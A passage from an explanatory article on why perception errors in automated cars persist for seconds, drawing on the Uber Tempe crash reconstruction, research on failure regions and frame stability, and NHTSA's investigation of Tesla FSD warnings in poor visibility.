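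Safety fell as this probability rose. As it approached 0.5, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict the crossing, and the car didn't brake. By the usual definition, the missed-detection rate was zero throughout.

Let *q* be the probability that the software loses an object's history between one frame and the next, and suppose that a usable speed estimate requires *k* unbroken links between consecutive frames. If losses are independent, the software has enough history in a share (1 − *q*)ᵏ of frames. For five links, that share is 95% if *q* is 0.01, 59% if *q* is 0.1 and 3% if *q* is 0.5. At 0.5, the planner therefore receives accurate positions but almost never a direction of travel.

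The vehicle in the earlier experiment was always in the car's path, so its position alone was a reason to slow down. The pedestrian starts outside the path and enters it later, so a planner given only the pedestrian's current position has no reason to brake until the pedestrian is in front of the car. Piazzoni and colleagues expect the same problem with a car that cuts in from another lane.

In another test, a pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road. The car failed even when the planner received a perfect list of objects, so the weakness was in the planner. Without that error-free run, it would have been easy to blame perception.

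Piazzoni and colleagues designed the tracking-loss test to reproduce a real crash, so it isn't independent evidence of how often such failures occur. It does show that tracking loss can cause a collision without any missed detections.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane street, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with lidar, radar and cameras, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

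The car was in the right lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h, or 20 m/s), and the woman was crossing from its left. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The system tracked her from then until the crash, but it kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
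| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. It then planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the system recognised an emergency for the first time. The car had travelled more than 80 metres in the 4.4 seconds since the system first detected her.

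For those 4.4 seconds, a test that counted missed detections would have recorded an almost perfect result, while one that counted wrong labels would have recorded a failure in every frame, because the system never labelled her a pedestrian. Neither test would have measured how long that period lasted.

### How changing labels became seconds of failure

A tracker can compensate for an isolated wrong label much as it does for an isolated miss, by using information from earlier frames. Suppose each frame has an independent 10% chance of a wrong label, and the tracker uses the majority label of the last five frames. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five labels are wrong, which happens about 0.9% of the time.

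Uber's system did close to the opposite. To predict an object's path, it combined the object's past positions with a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's past positions.

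Each change therefore did more damage than a wrong label in one frame. The system treated the woman as stationary for 0.3 seconds after the change to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, and for 0.1 seconds after the change to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. A single wrong frame in an otherwise steady sequence would cause two such resets, one when the label changes and another when it changes back.

But the lost history explains only part of the failure. The label stayed at "bicycle" for about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and the system still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It gave more weight to its assumption about where bicycles go than to the little it had recorded of her movement. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 m/s covers 5.6 metres, more than the width of a traffic lane, in the four seconds between the first lidar detection and the emergency. A system that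 had kept all the positions would have had strong evidence that she was moving sideways.

A correct label might not have been enough either. The system's design made no allowance for jaywalking, so it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could use her observed speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it labelled her a pedestrian continuously. The NTSB attributes the wrong prediction to the combination of the labels, the discarded history and the missing goal.

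After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. That version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and would have begun to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the software included other improvements, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped on its own.

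### Braking rules and the safety driver

Recognising the emergency did not trigger immediate braking. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, a delay Uber called action suppression. During the wait, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert the operator that the wait had begun.

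If the hazard remained after the one-second delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, the system sounded an alert and began to slow gently. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The car, which was already slowing for a planned right turn, hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber introduced the wait because it was worried about false alarms, which are one kind of perception error, but the wait made another kind more dangerous. Uber removed the wait after the crash and said that false alarms hadn't increased, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

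We can roughly estimate how much the braking rules mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at about 70 km/h. If it had started braking immediately, within its limits on deceleration and on how quickly deceleration could increase, it would have hit her at around 56 km/h, because it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s². Uber later raised the second limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, the car would have slowed to around 37 km/h and arrived about a quarter of a second later, giving her a little more time to get clear.

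The car needed about 41 metres to stop completely within the original limits. It was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash, so the correct prediction came about a second too late for a stop. The late prediction made the situation an emergency, and the braking rules then prevented most of what the car could still have done.

Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. In the simulation, emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. The result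 is optimistic because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

The operator was the remaining safeguard. About 6 seconds before impact, she looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked up about 1 second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

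The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak supervision by the state of Arizona. The perception error therefore did not cause the Tempe crash alone. It lasted for seconds, and it was fatal because none of the safeguards behind it worked.

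Uber's crash record contained few signs of the danger, although its cars had driven this test route about 50,000 times. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, only two involved the test car striking something. In one it hit a bent post, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator swerved. The dangerous situation was still foreseeable, because Uber's operators told the NTSB that they occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered it.

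### Systems that tolerate noise and lost frames

Other tests found that a self-driving system can work with quite imperfect perception. Researchers at NVIDIA and the University of California, San Diego varied the quality of perception in an industrial driving system to see how much its safety suffered (Zhao, Hari and colleagues, *Suraksha*, 2021). The system tolerated up to 10% noise and delay in perception, even in the harder driving situations. The researchers concluded that a developer could accept small inaccuracies in each frame, or process fewer camera frames, to reduce power consumption.

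*Zhuyi*, a related NVIDIA study, estimates the lowest frame rate at which a car can drive safely and updates the estimate as the situation changes. In the scenarios tested, an industrial multi-camera system stayed safe while processing at most 36% as many frames as a standard system running at 30 frames a second.

If we counted every unprocessed frame as an error, that system would have an error rate of at least 64%. But it would still process about 11 frames a second (36% of 30). If those frames are evenly spaced, the car receives a new one every 0.09 seconds and, at 20 m/s, travels less than 2 metres between them. If the missing 64% formed a single block in a ten-second approach at the same speed, the car would travel 128 metres without new information. The NVIDIA result therefore fits the car-following experiment, in which the car could handle many missing frames as long as the gaps were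 short.

This is consistent with what happened in Tempe. Uber's system had sensor data on the woman for more than five seconds, and a lower frame rate would have been a minor problem if the software had kept a record of her earlier positions. The 10% tolerance also depends on the system and the situations tested. Zhao and colleagues found that the demands on perception varied with the difficulty of the situation, so a tolerance measured in one set of situations may not hold in another.

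A car can also lose frames when its computer can't keep up. *ADPerf* (2025) examines this problem in Apollo and in Autoware, another driving system. It models the stages of obstacle detection as a chain of queues and identifies detecting obstacles in three dimensions as a critical bottleneck. The *ADPerf* tool generates lidar scans to test this stage, measures the delays, and checks how dropped frames affect the predicted paths of other road users. A planned reduction in frame rate can keep the gaps even, but an overloaded computer may drop several frames in a row.

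## Why wrong frames come in runs

The two-state chain from the first section reproduces bursts of wrong frames but doesn't explain them. An explanation comes from older research on the reliability of radar and nuclear reactor software.

### Failure regions

We can treat every possible input to a program as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the input, which for a camera image means at least one per pixel. A failure region is a set of similar inputs, all or most of which the program gets wrong. Successive frames from a moving car usually differ very little, so a drive follows a nearly continuous path through this space. Once the path enters a failure region, it stays there until the scene changes enough.

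Paul Ammann and John Knight mapped some failure regions in a paper included in Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987). They used programs that students had written to process radar tracks. For each fault, they varied two input numbers across a grid, held the others fixed and marked where the output was wrong. The wrong points formed solid patches at the resolution of the grid. The patches differed so much in size that Ammann and Knight spaced the grid points 0.2 apart for one and 0.000001 apart for another.

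Data diversity is a method of trying to recover from a program's failure by running the program again on slightly altered data. If a program fails with probability *p*, and an altered input fails again with probability *q*, the program and *n* retries all fail with probability *pq*ⁿ. But *q* depends on the size of the region of inputs that cause the failure and on how far the alteration moves the input. If *q* is always 0.5, three retries leave an eighth of the failures. If *q* is instead 0 for half the failures and 1 for the other half, its average is still 0.5, but half the failures remain after any number of retries.

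In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop studied how the path through the inputs affects when programs fail. He examined 30 defects in two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, and the inputs that triggered each defect formed connected regions. When he fed the programs unrelated random inputs, the chance of failure was the same in every cycle. He then changed each input by only a small random step per cycle, as in a real reactor. The average failure rate hardly changed, but a failure became less likely the longer the program had run without one, because the inputs had probably moved away from the regions that cause failures.

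In one of Bishop's simulations, the failure region filled 10% of the input space and no step between successive inputs exceeded 3% of the input range. After a failure ended, the program ran correctly for more than 100 cycles on average, compared with nine if the inputs had been unrelated. If the failure rate stays at 10%, the average failure must lengthen in proportion, from about 1.1 cycles to more than 11. Bishop concludes that failures will tend to come in bursts separated by long quiet periods, and that restarting the software won't help much while the inputs stay similar.

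In his model, the average burst lasts more cycles as the time steps get shorter, so a higher frame rate doesn't reduce the number of seconds a failure lasts. Suppose a detector misses a stationary car at distances between 60 and 40 metres. A car approaching at 15 m/s takes 1.3 seconds to cross that range, which is 13 frames at 10 frames a second or 40 frames at 30. At 30 m/s the failure lasts half as long, but the approaching car still covers 20 metres without a detection. If it stops within the range, the failure can last until something in the scene moves.

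Bishop adds that an input can step over a region narrower than the step. Narrow regions would therefore produce isolated wrong frames, and wide ones bursts. Direction matters too, since a long, thin region takes many steps to cross lengthwise but few to cross sideways. A detector that fails at one viewing angle might miss a parked car throughout a straight approach, but only briefly while the self-driving car is turning.

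A test on unrelated photographs resembles Bishop's random inputs. It can measure the average error rate but not the length of the bursts. Most benchmarks for YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, still score individual images, according to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025).

The radar and reactor programs took short lists of numbers as input and followed rules people had written. A neural network takes far more numbers and learns its rules from examples, so its failure regions might be much more irregular. Tests on neighbouring video frames give some idea of how irregular they are.

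### Twenty frames around a photograph

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, picked one frame at random from each of several thousand videos, along with up to ten frames (about 0.3 seconds) on either side. Neighbouring frames can look different if the camera or the object moves quickly, so four people compared them with the original. They saw one pair at a time, because viewers of a whole sequence can overlook large changes. They rejected pairs with significant motion, blur or change of background, and pairs in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. About 81% of the pairs passed, leaving 3,139 sets with a median of 20 similar frames each.

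The researchers then scored 45 image classifiers on their ordinary accuracy on the original frames, and again by counting a set as correct only if the classifier was right on every similar frame. The median drop was 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and 10 on the other. The best classifier on the first collection, a version of ResNet-152, fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. Three object detectors lost a median of 14 points on the standard detection score, mean average precision.

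Large differences between frames explain little of this drop. Without the human review, ResNet-152's drop would have been only 1.8 points larger on the first collection and 1.1 points larger on the second. An earlier study of nearby frames found a loss of only about 3%, mainly because it used a less strict score.

Shankar and colleagues rightly present these results as evidence that classifiers are fragile, but the results also show that errors cluster. ResNet-152 was wrong on 15.2% of the original frames. If its errors were independent, it would get every frame right in only 4% of sets of about 20 frames, but it did so in 70.2%.

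If the neighbouring frames are about as difficult as the original, 15.2% of all frames are wrong, and they all lie in the 29.8% of sets that contain an error. So about half the frames in those sets are wrong. That average could come from sets in which right and wrong answers alternate, from a mixture of sets with one wrong frame and sets with only wrong frames, or anything in between. We can't tell from the two published scores which of these is true. The videos also show animals and vehicles in general rather than the view from a car.

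### Shifting an image by one pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved or resized 1,000 photographs by a single pixel each. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing classifiers. People can't see the difference, but for some networks and types of edit, the top label changed up to 30% of the time.

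The 30% figure is for photographs shrunk to about 100 pixels and placed on a larger background. For photographs close to the networks' standard input size, the label changed about 10% of the time. The difference seems to depend on how closely an image resembles the training data. When Azulay and Weiss sorted ordinary crops by their similarity to the nearest training images, the label almost never changed for the most similar crops and changed nearly 30% of the time for the least similar.

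A small shift in an object's position can change a convolutional network's answer for two reasons. The first is that many layers keep only every second response to save computation. These networks apply the same small filters all over an image, so a shifted object should produce the same response in a shifted place. But if a filter reacts only when a wheel is exactly centred, discarding half the responses may leave it able to detect the wheel at an even pixel and not at an odd one. The second reason is that training on shifted copies of the images, which should correct this, taught the networks to ignore shifts only in images similar to the training images. Blurring the responses before discarding any is a standard remedy from signal processing, but in tests on shrunken photographs it still left about a 15% chance that a shift would change the answer.

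Newer networks are steadier, but not all of them are. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the edges of a crop by one pixel, which imitates a slight turn of a camera. The label changed 5.5% of the time for ResNet-50, an older network, and 2.4% of the time for DINOv2, a much larger one. Open-CLIP, a model trained on about two billion images, did no better than ResNet-50. For nearly 40% of images, a one-pixel shift could also alter DINOv2's internal description enough that a different photograph became the closest match.

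The 2.4% is less reassuring for a car than it looks, because it implies that most of DINOv2's errors persist when the camera moves slightly, as the idea of solid failure regions predicts. DINOv2 labelled 15.9% of the images wrongly. If its errors on an image and on the shifted copy were independent, one label would be right and the other wrong in at least 26% of pairs. The label changed in only 2.4% of pairs, and some of those changes must have been from one wrong label to another. A nine-pixel shift raised the figure only to 4.1%.

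Shifman and Weiss's method can remove most of the remaining changes. It selects part of the image by a fixed rule and classifies only that part, so two neighbouring images usually give the network identical input. The method raised the share of images on which no one-pixel shift could change DINOv2's label from 93.5% to 98.8%, but lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%.

Models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the pixels that left one edge around to the other. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. Any single shift changed the answer only 7% to 8% of the time, so the changes were concentrated in a minority of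 images. The questions came from a deliberately difficult test, and the figures aren't comparable with those for classifiers. Answers that stayed the same under every change were more often correct, though some were still wrong.

### Flicker and persistent error

These experiments show two patterns that affect a car differently. In flicker, the output changes between neighbouring frames although the scene has hardly changed. In a persistent error, the same wrong output repeats across neighbouring frames.

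*Albireo* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in video with limited computing power, explains why detections flicker. A detector reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and a slight blur, a change of light or a partial obstruction can push the confidence for a visible object just below that threshold for one frame. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) gives an example in which a pedestrian walks along a pavement behind roadside plants. A system that judges each frame separately loses the pedestrian in frames 7 and 9 but detects them in frame 8.

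Flicker remains common in current models. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measures it in drone video, using models that label every pixel. Between sampled frames, 16% to 29% of pixels changed label, depending on the model. The drone's movement caused some of these changes, but correcting one model's output for it lowered that model's average over five scenes only from 30% to 26%.

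Flicker and long runs of errors can occur together. A detector may switch between several labels that are all wrong, as Uber's system did in Tempe. This counts as flicker when measured by label changes, but as one long error when measured by correctness. Unusual images can cause both problems, perhaps because a network trained on nothing similar may not settle on one label, and few of the labels it produces will be right.

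### What makes an error last

An error lasts as long as its cause does. An unusual object stays unusual the whole time the car is approaching it. A person lying down or crouching may hold that pose for many seconds, and a grey car in front of a grey wall has poor contrast in every frame until the viewing angle changes. Poor light or bad weather can last for a whole drive.

Distance and obstruction usually become less of a problem as the car gets closer. A distant object is hard to detect because it covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses, so the important measure is how far away it is when the detector first finds it. If a car needs 22 metres to stop, the earlier misses are harmless when the detector first finds an obstacle at 40 metres, but not when it first finds it at 20 metres. A pedestrian behind a parked van may first come into view at much less than 20 metres.

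Rare cases are difficult partly because of how engineers train a network. Hu points out in *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* that a training set covers only some of the situations on real roads. The network may also fail in situations the set does cover, because training minimises the average error over the whole set. Suppose 10 of a million training examples show a person in a wheelchair seen from the side. A network that fails on all ten adds only 0.001 percentage points to its overall error rate, so training does little to correct the failure. A car that meets such a person could then get the wrong output in every frame of the encounter.

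Training photographs are also more uniform than they seem. Azulay and Weiss found that almost all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers show the dog's face in close-up at the centre. A network can do well on those pictures without learning to recognise a terrier far away among other things. The same imbalance can affect how well a network recognises a familiar road user from an unfamiliar side, such as a cyclist from directly behind.

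Measurements from recorded drives are consistent with errors that last for seconds. In *TRIM*, the lidar detector CenterPoint missed at least one road user in 918 of 6,019 frames, or 15%. The count covers an area up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side, and treats an object as missed if the detector placed it more than 3 metres from its true position. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor described earlier, which tracks the detector's internal activity, ranked them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When predicting misses 2.5 seconds ahead, it ranked them correctly 67% of the time.

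The researchers suggest that this ability to predict failures may come partly from errors that persist. If the detector misses a road user now and still misses them 2.5 seconds later, recognising the first miss is enough to predict the second. But a busy street also stays busy for 2.5 seconds, so the later miss may involve a different road user. Tracking each road user separately would distinguish these explanations.

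### What smoothing can fix

Smoothing combines the outputs of several frames, for instance by a majority vote or by carrying a lost object forward. It works when the errors differ between neighbouring frames. In the earlier example, a five-frame vote reduced independent errors from 10% to about 0.9%. Suppose instead that half the wrong frames come from scenes in which every frame is wrong, and the other half are independent errors. The vote removes nearly all the independent errors but none of the others, so the error rate falls only to 5.1%, and voting over more frames can't bring it below 5%.

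A majority vote over several frames can make errors more likely. If a detector is wrong in 60% of a scene's frames, and those errors are independent of one another, a five-frame majority is wrong 68% of the time, because the vote discards correct detections that are in the minority. A planner that reacted to a single detection would do better in that scene, but it would also react to more false alarms.

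*Albireo* limits its smoothing accordingly. The software fills in a lost object only if the detector was recently confident about it, and for at most two frames in a row. At 30 frames a second, two frames last 0.07 seconds, which is enough to cover only a brief flicker. In the example with the pedestrian behind the plants, a system that used past frames detected the pedestrian for longer but still lost them in frame 8.

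Improvements credited to smoothing may also come from other parts of the system. *WASABI* (2026) describes a system that stabilises a car's map of the lanes around it, partly by a majority vote over ten frames. The system reduced the rate at which reported connections between lanes appeared and disappeared by 63%, and label flicker by 30%. But with tracking and voting switched off, the reductions were still 61% and 29%, because most of the improvement came from another step that corrects the output. Tracking also lowered the detection score slightly, from 0.422 to 0.412, because the system withheld each new lane until it had matched it three times.

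### Checking for objects that vanish

Flicker is easier to find than persistent error because the detector's output is inconsistent from frame to frame. Researchers at the University of Southern California and Arizona State University used this inconsistency to test detectors without human labels. According to a 2019 article from USC's Viterbi engineering school, they wrote down conditions that any sensible output should meet. For example, a detector that finds a car in one frame should find one nearby in the next. They expressed these conditions in Timed Quality Temporal Logic, a mathematical notation that lets a computer check them across a whole video.

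The team applied the method to two detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO, on recorded driving scenes. Most violations involved objects that the detector missed or mislabelled, and phantom objects were also common. In one case the detector mistook a cyclist seen from behind for a pedestrian, apparently because the tyre looked like a thin vertical line.

Because the method needs no labels, developers could run it on far more video than people could annotate. It will sometimes flag a correct output, since real objects disappear behind others. More seriously, a detector that misses a pedestrian in every frame passes the check because its output is consistent. Hu raises a similar objection to the method in *Failing to Learn*, which also searches unlabelled recordings for missed objects and may overlook an object that is missing from several frames in a row. A frozen camera feed would also pass, because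 the software processes the same image repeatedly and gives consistent output.

The detector's confidence doesn't solve the problem either. In *TRIM*, ranking frames by their highest confidence score was worse than guessing at finding the frames with misses, probably because those frames tended to contain more objects, some of which the detector found easily. The trained monitor did better, but its best version raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without misses when set to catch 95% of the frames with them.

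Hu therefore proposes comparing the detector's output with an outside reference, such as another sensor, another vehicle or a shared model of the surroundings. This comparison can reveal an object that the detector has missed from the start, unless the reference misses it too.

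## Camera errors in glare, fog and dust

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.01% of frames in ordinary light and on 5% of frames when the car faces a low sun, which happens for 1% of its driving time. These rates are invented, but they show how an average can hide a dangerous condition. The average error rate is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.06%

About 83% of the camera's error time falls in the 1% of driving time when the sun is ahead. On average, the camera is wrong for 0.36 seconds in an hour of ordinary light and for 30 seconds in ten minutes of driving into the sun. Someone who knew only the overall average error rate would expect 0.36 seconds of error in those ten minutes.

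Long failures are concentrated in the same way. If bursts average 30 frames, or one second, in both conditions, the two-state chain gives about four bursts of two seconds or more during the ten minutes facing the sun, and one every 20 hours in ordinary light.

The average error rate also depends on when and where the car is driven. A car driven west for an hour every evening, facing a low sun for ten minutes of it, has an error rate of 0.84% on that drive, 14 times the average. Tests run only around midday would give a rate of 0.01%. For a fleet that spends 1% of its time facing a low sun, 0.06% is the right figure for estimating total failure time, but engineers also need the separate rates to decide what to fix. Halving the error rate in low sun would cut the average by 42%, compared with 8% for halving the rate in ordinary light.

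### Why many frames and cameras fail together

A camera pixel can register only a limited amount of light. Where sunlight exceeds that limit, the image is plain white and a car there doesn't show. The lens and windscreen also scatter some of the sunlight over the rest of the image, which lowers its contrast. A shorter exposure recovers detail in the bright areas but darkens the shaded ones, such as the back of a lorry with the sun behind it.

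The sun moves about 2.5 degrees across the sky in ten minutes, so on a straight road it stays in nearly the same part of the image for thousands of frames. It is in view of all the forward-facing cameras at once. The side and rear cameras may still work well, but they can't see the car ahead.

Fog scatters light travelling from an object to the camera and adds a grey veil, so contrast falls with distance. If visibility *V* is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, then at distance *d* it keeps 0.05ᵈᐟⱽ of its contrast. With a visibility of 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22% of its contrast, and one 25 metres ahead keeps 47%. This loss affects every frame and every camera that looks through the same air. The detector may still find the car ahead as the distance shrinks, but perhaps too late for the self-driving car to stop.

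Airborne dust has a similar effect, and a car following another on a dirt road can stay in the dust cloud for minutes. Dust can also settle on the glass in front of a camera and stay there after the air clears. This may disable one camera and leave the others working.

### Measurements in poor light and weather

*Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) reports that errors increased with glare in tests of a robot rather than a car. The robot uses depth measurements to map free space and obstacles. With a standard mapping method, its false-obstacle rate was 0.9% at the lowest of three glare levels, 16.8% at the middle level and 43.2% at the highest. At the highest level, the robot made an emergency stop about every 1.5 metres, and its navigation success rate fell from 100% to 28.6%.

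The researchers also tried several remedies. Under the strongest glare, a filter that compares measurements over time to decide which to reject lowered the false-obstacle rate from 43.2% to 24.5%. A method that estimates each measurement's reliability and suppresses the unreliable ones lowered it to 5.6%. We would expect the time-based filter to do worse if glare produces the same phantom obstacle in many successive frames.

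*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares a detector's output on sample road images. In fog, the detector found fewer objects than in clear weather but still found large vehicles. It did worst at night. In the example shown, it found a nearby vehicle but missed several pedestrians and buses. The images show which objects the detector misses first, but there are too few of them to estimate an error rate.

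Light can also change within seconds, as when a car leaves a dark tunnel and sunlight saturates an ordinary camera. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026) tracks detections of two vehicles during a drive through a tunnel and finds that a short-wave infrared (SWIR) camera handles the glare better. The researchers also report an advantage for objects with little contrast against their background. However, they chose these scenes because SWIR had an advantage in them, and they concede that it may not be better for every distant object.

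Flashing lights affect detectors differently from steady sunlight. In *PaniCar* (2025), researchers filmed a grey Ford Fiesta with emergency lights on its roof from five metres away and ran four detectors on the video. The detectors' confidence stayed high in good light and in the dark with the emergency lights off. In the dark with the lights on, it varied more widely from frame to frame, which can make detections appear and disappear.

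In the simulated drives of *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), slight changes in the sun's height had a large effect on how well the software perceived a stop sign. But the researchers had also altered the sign's appearance in those tests, so the results don't isolate the effect of the sun.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies entirely on cameras to perceive the road. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, so a human driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. NHTSA regulates vehicle safety in the United States and can seek recalls, unlike the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash.

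NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions with FSD on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. According to Green Car Reports, the fatal crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023 and involved a 2021 Model Y. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA attributed the poor visibility to "relatively common traffic occurrences".

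On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's summary of the new stage, again titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, with one death and one injury. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. The vehicle total counts vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they have failed.

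### How the warning should work

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the camera images are too poor and warn the driver. The investigation focuses on this warning. A supervised system can perform poorly in fog and still be safe if the driver is warned in time.

A warning takes time, because the software must recognise the poor visibility, decide whether FSD should stay on, and alert the driver, who must then understand the problem and act. NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asks Tesla how long the software's steps take and which conditions it can't recognise at all. If the software needs two seconds and the driver needs two and a half, a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) travels 112 metres before it starts to brake, and another 39 metres while braking to a stop at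 8 m/s².

A more sensitive warning would react sooner but raise more false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of frames with a low sun and only 5% of frames in ordinary light. Because low sun makes up 1% of driving time, about 84% of the flagged frames would be false alarms. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the warning. The monitor could wait for several seconds of bad frames before warning the driver, but that would also delay the real warnings.

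In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond. A driver looking out of the window is more likely to miss a silent yellow alert, though wanting to reduce annoyance from false alarms would be understandable. The agency has also asked how many correct and false detections two versions of the warning software made, and how many of their training examples contain fog, glare or dust.

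### Late warnings and lost cars

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. NHTSA adds that the drivers may not have known FSD could no longer respond properly to hazards, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system either didn't recognise the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A tracker with a longer memory could have helped only where FSD had detected the vehicle before losing it, and NHTSA doesn't say how long those failures lasted.

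These crashes also show why a camera-based warning is a weak safeguard against camera failures. If the software misclassifies a washed-out image as an empty road, it may report neither the car ahead nor the poor visibility.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned that the warning is inadequate with or without the update, but it has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

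### How many crashes, over how many miles

The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. The agency learns of many crashes through a standing order that requires manufacturers to report them. In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), it queried numerous Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crash. The report on the fatal Arizona crash took seven months.

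Someone must also establish that visibility was poor. A crash into a stopped car may be recorded as a simple rear-end collision unless the driver or the police report glare or video shows it.

Neither the nine crashes nor a complete count would give a crash rate without the number of miles driven in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage with FSD and with its other driving modes, but not for a breakdown by visibility. Suppose FSD drove a billion miles, 1% of them in poor visibility (these figures are also invented). Nine crashes would be one per 111 million miles overall but one per 1.1 million miles in poor visibility. In its July letter, NHTSA does ask for something closer to a conditional error rate, namely the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

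### Tesla's response

Tesla says its driver-assistance systems require a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, as CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports. According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare.

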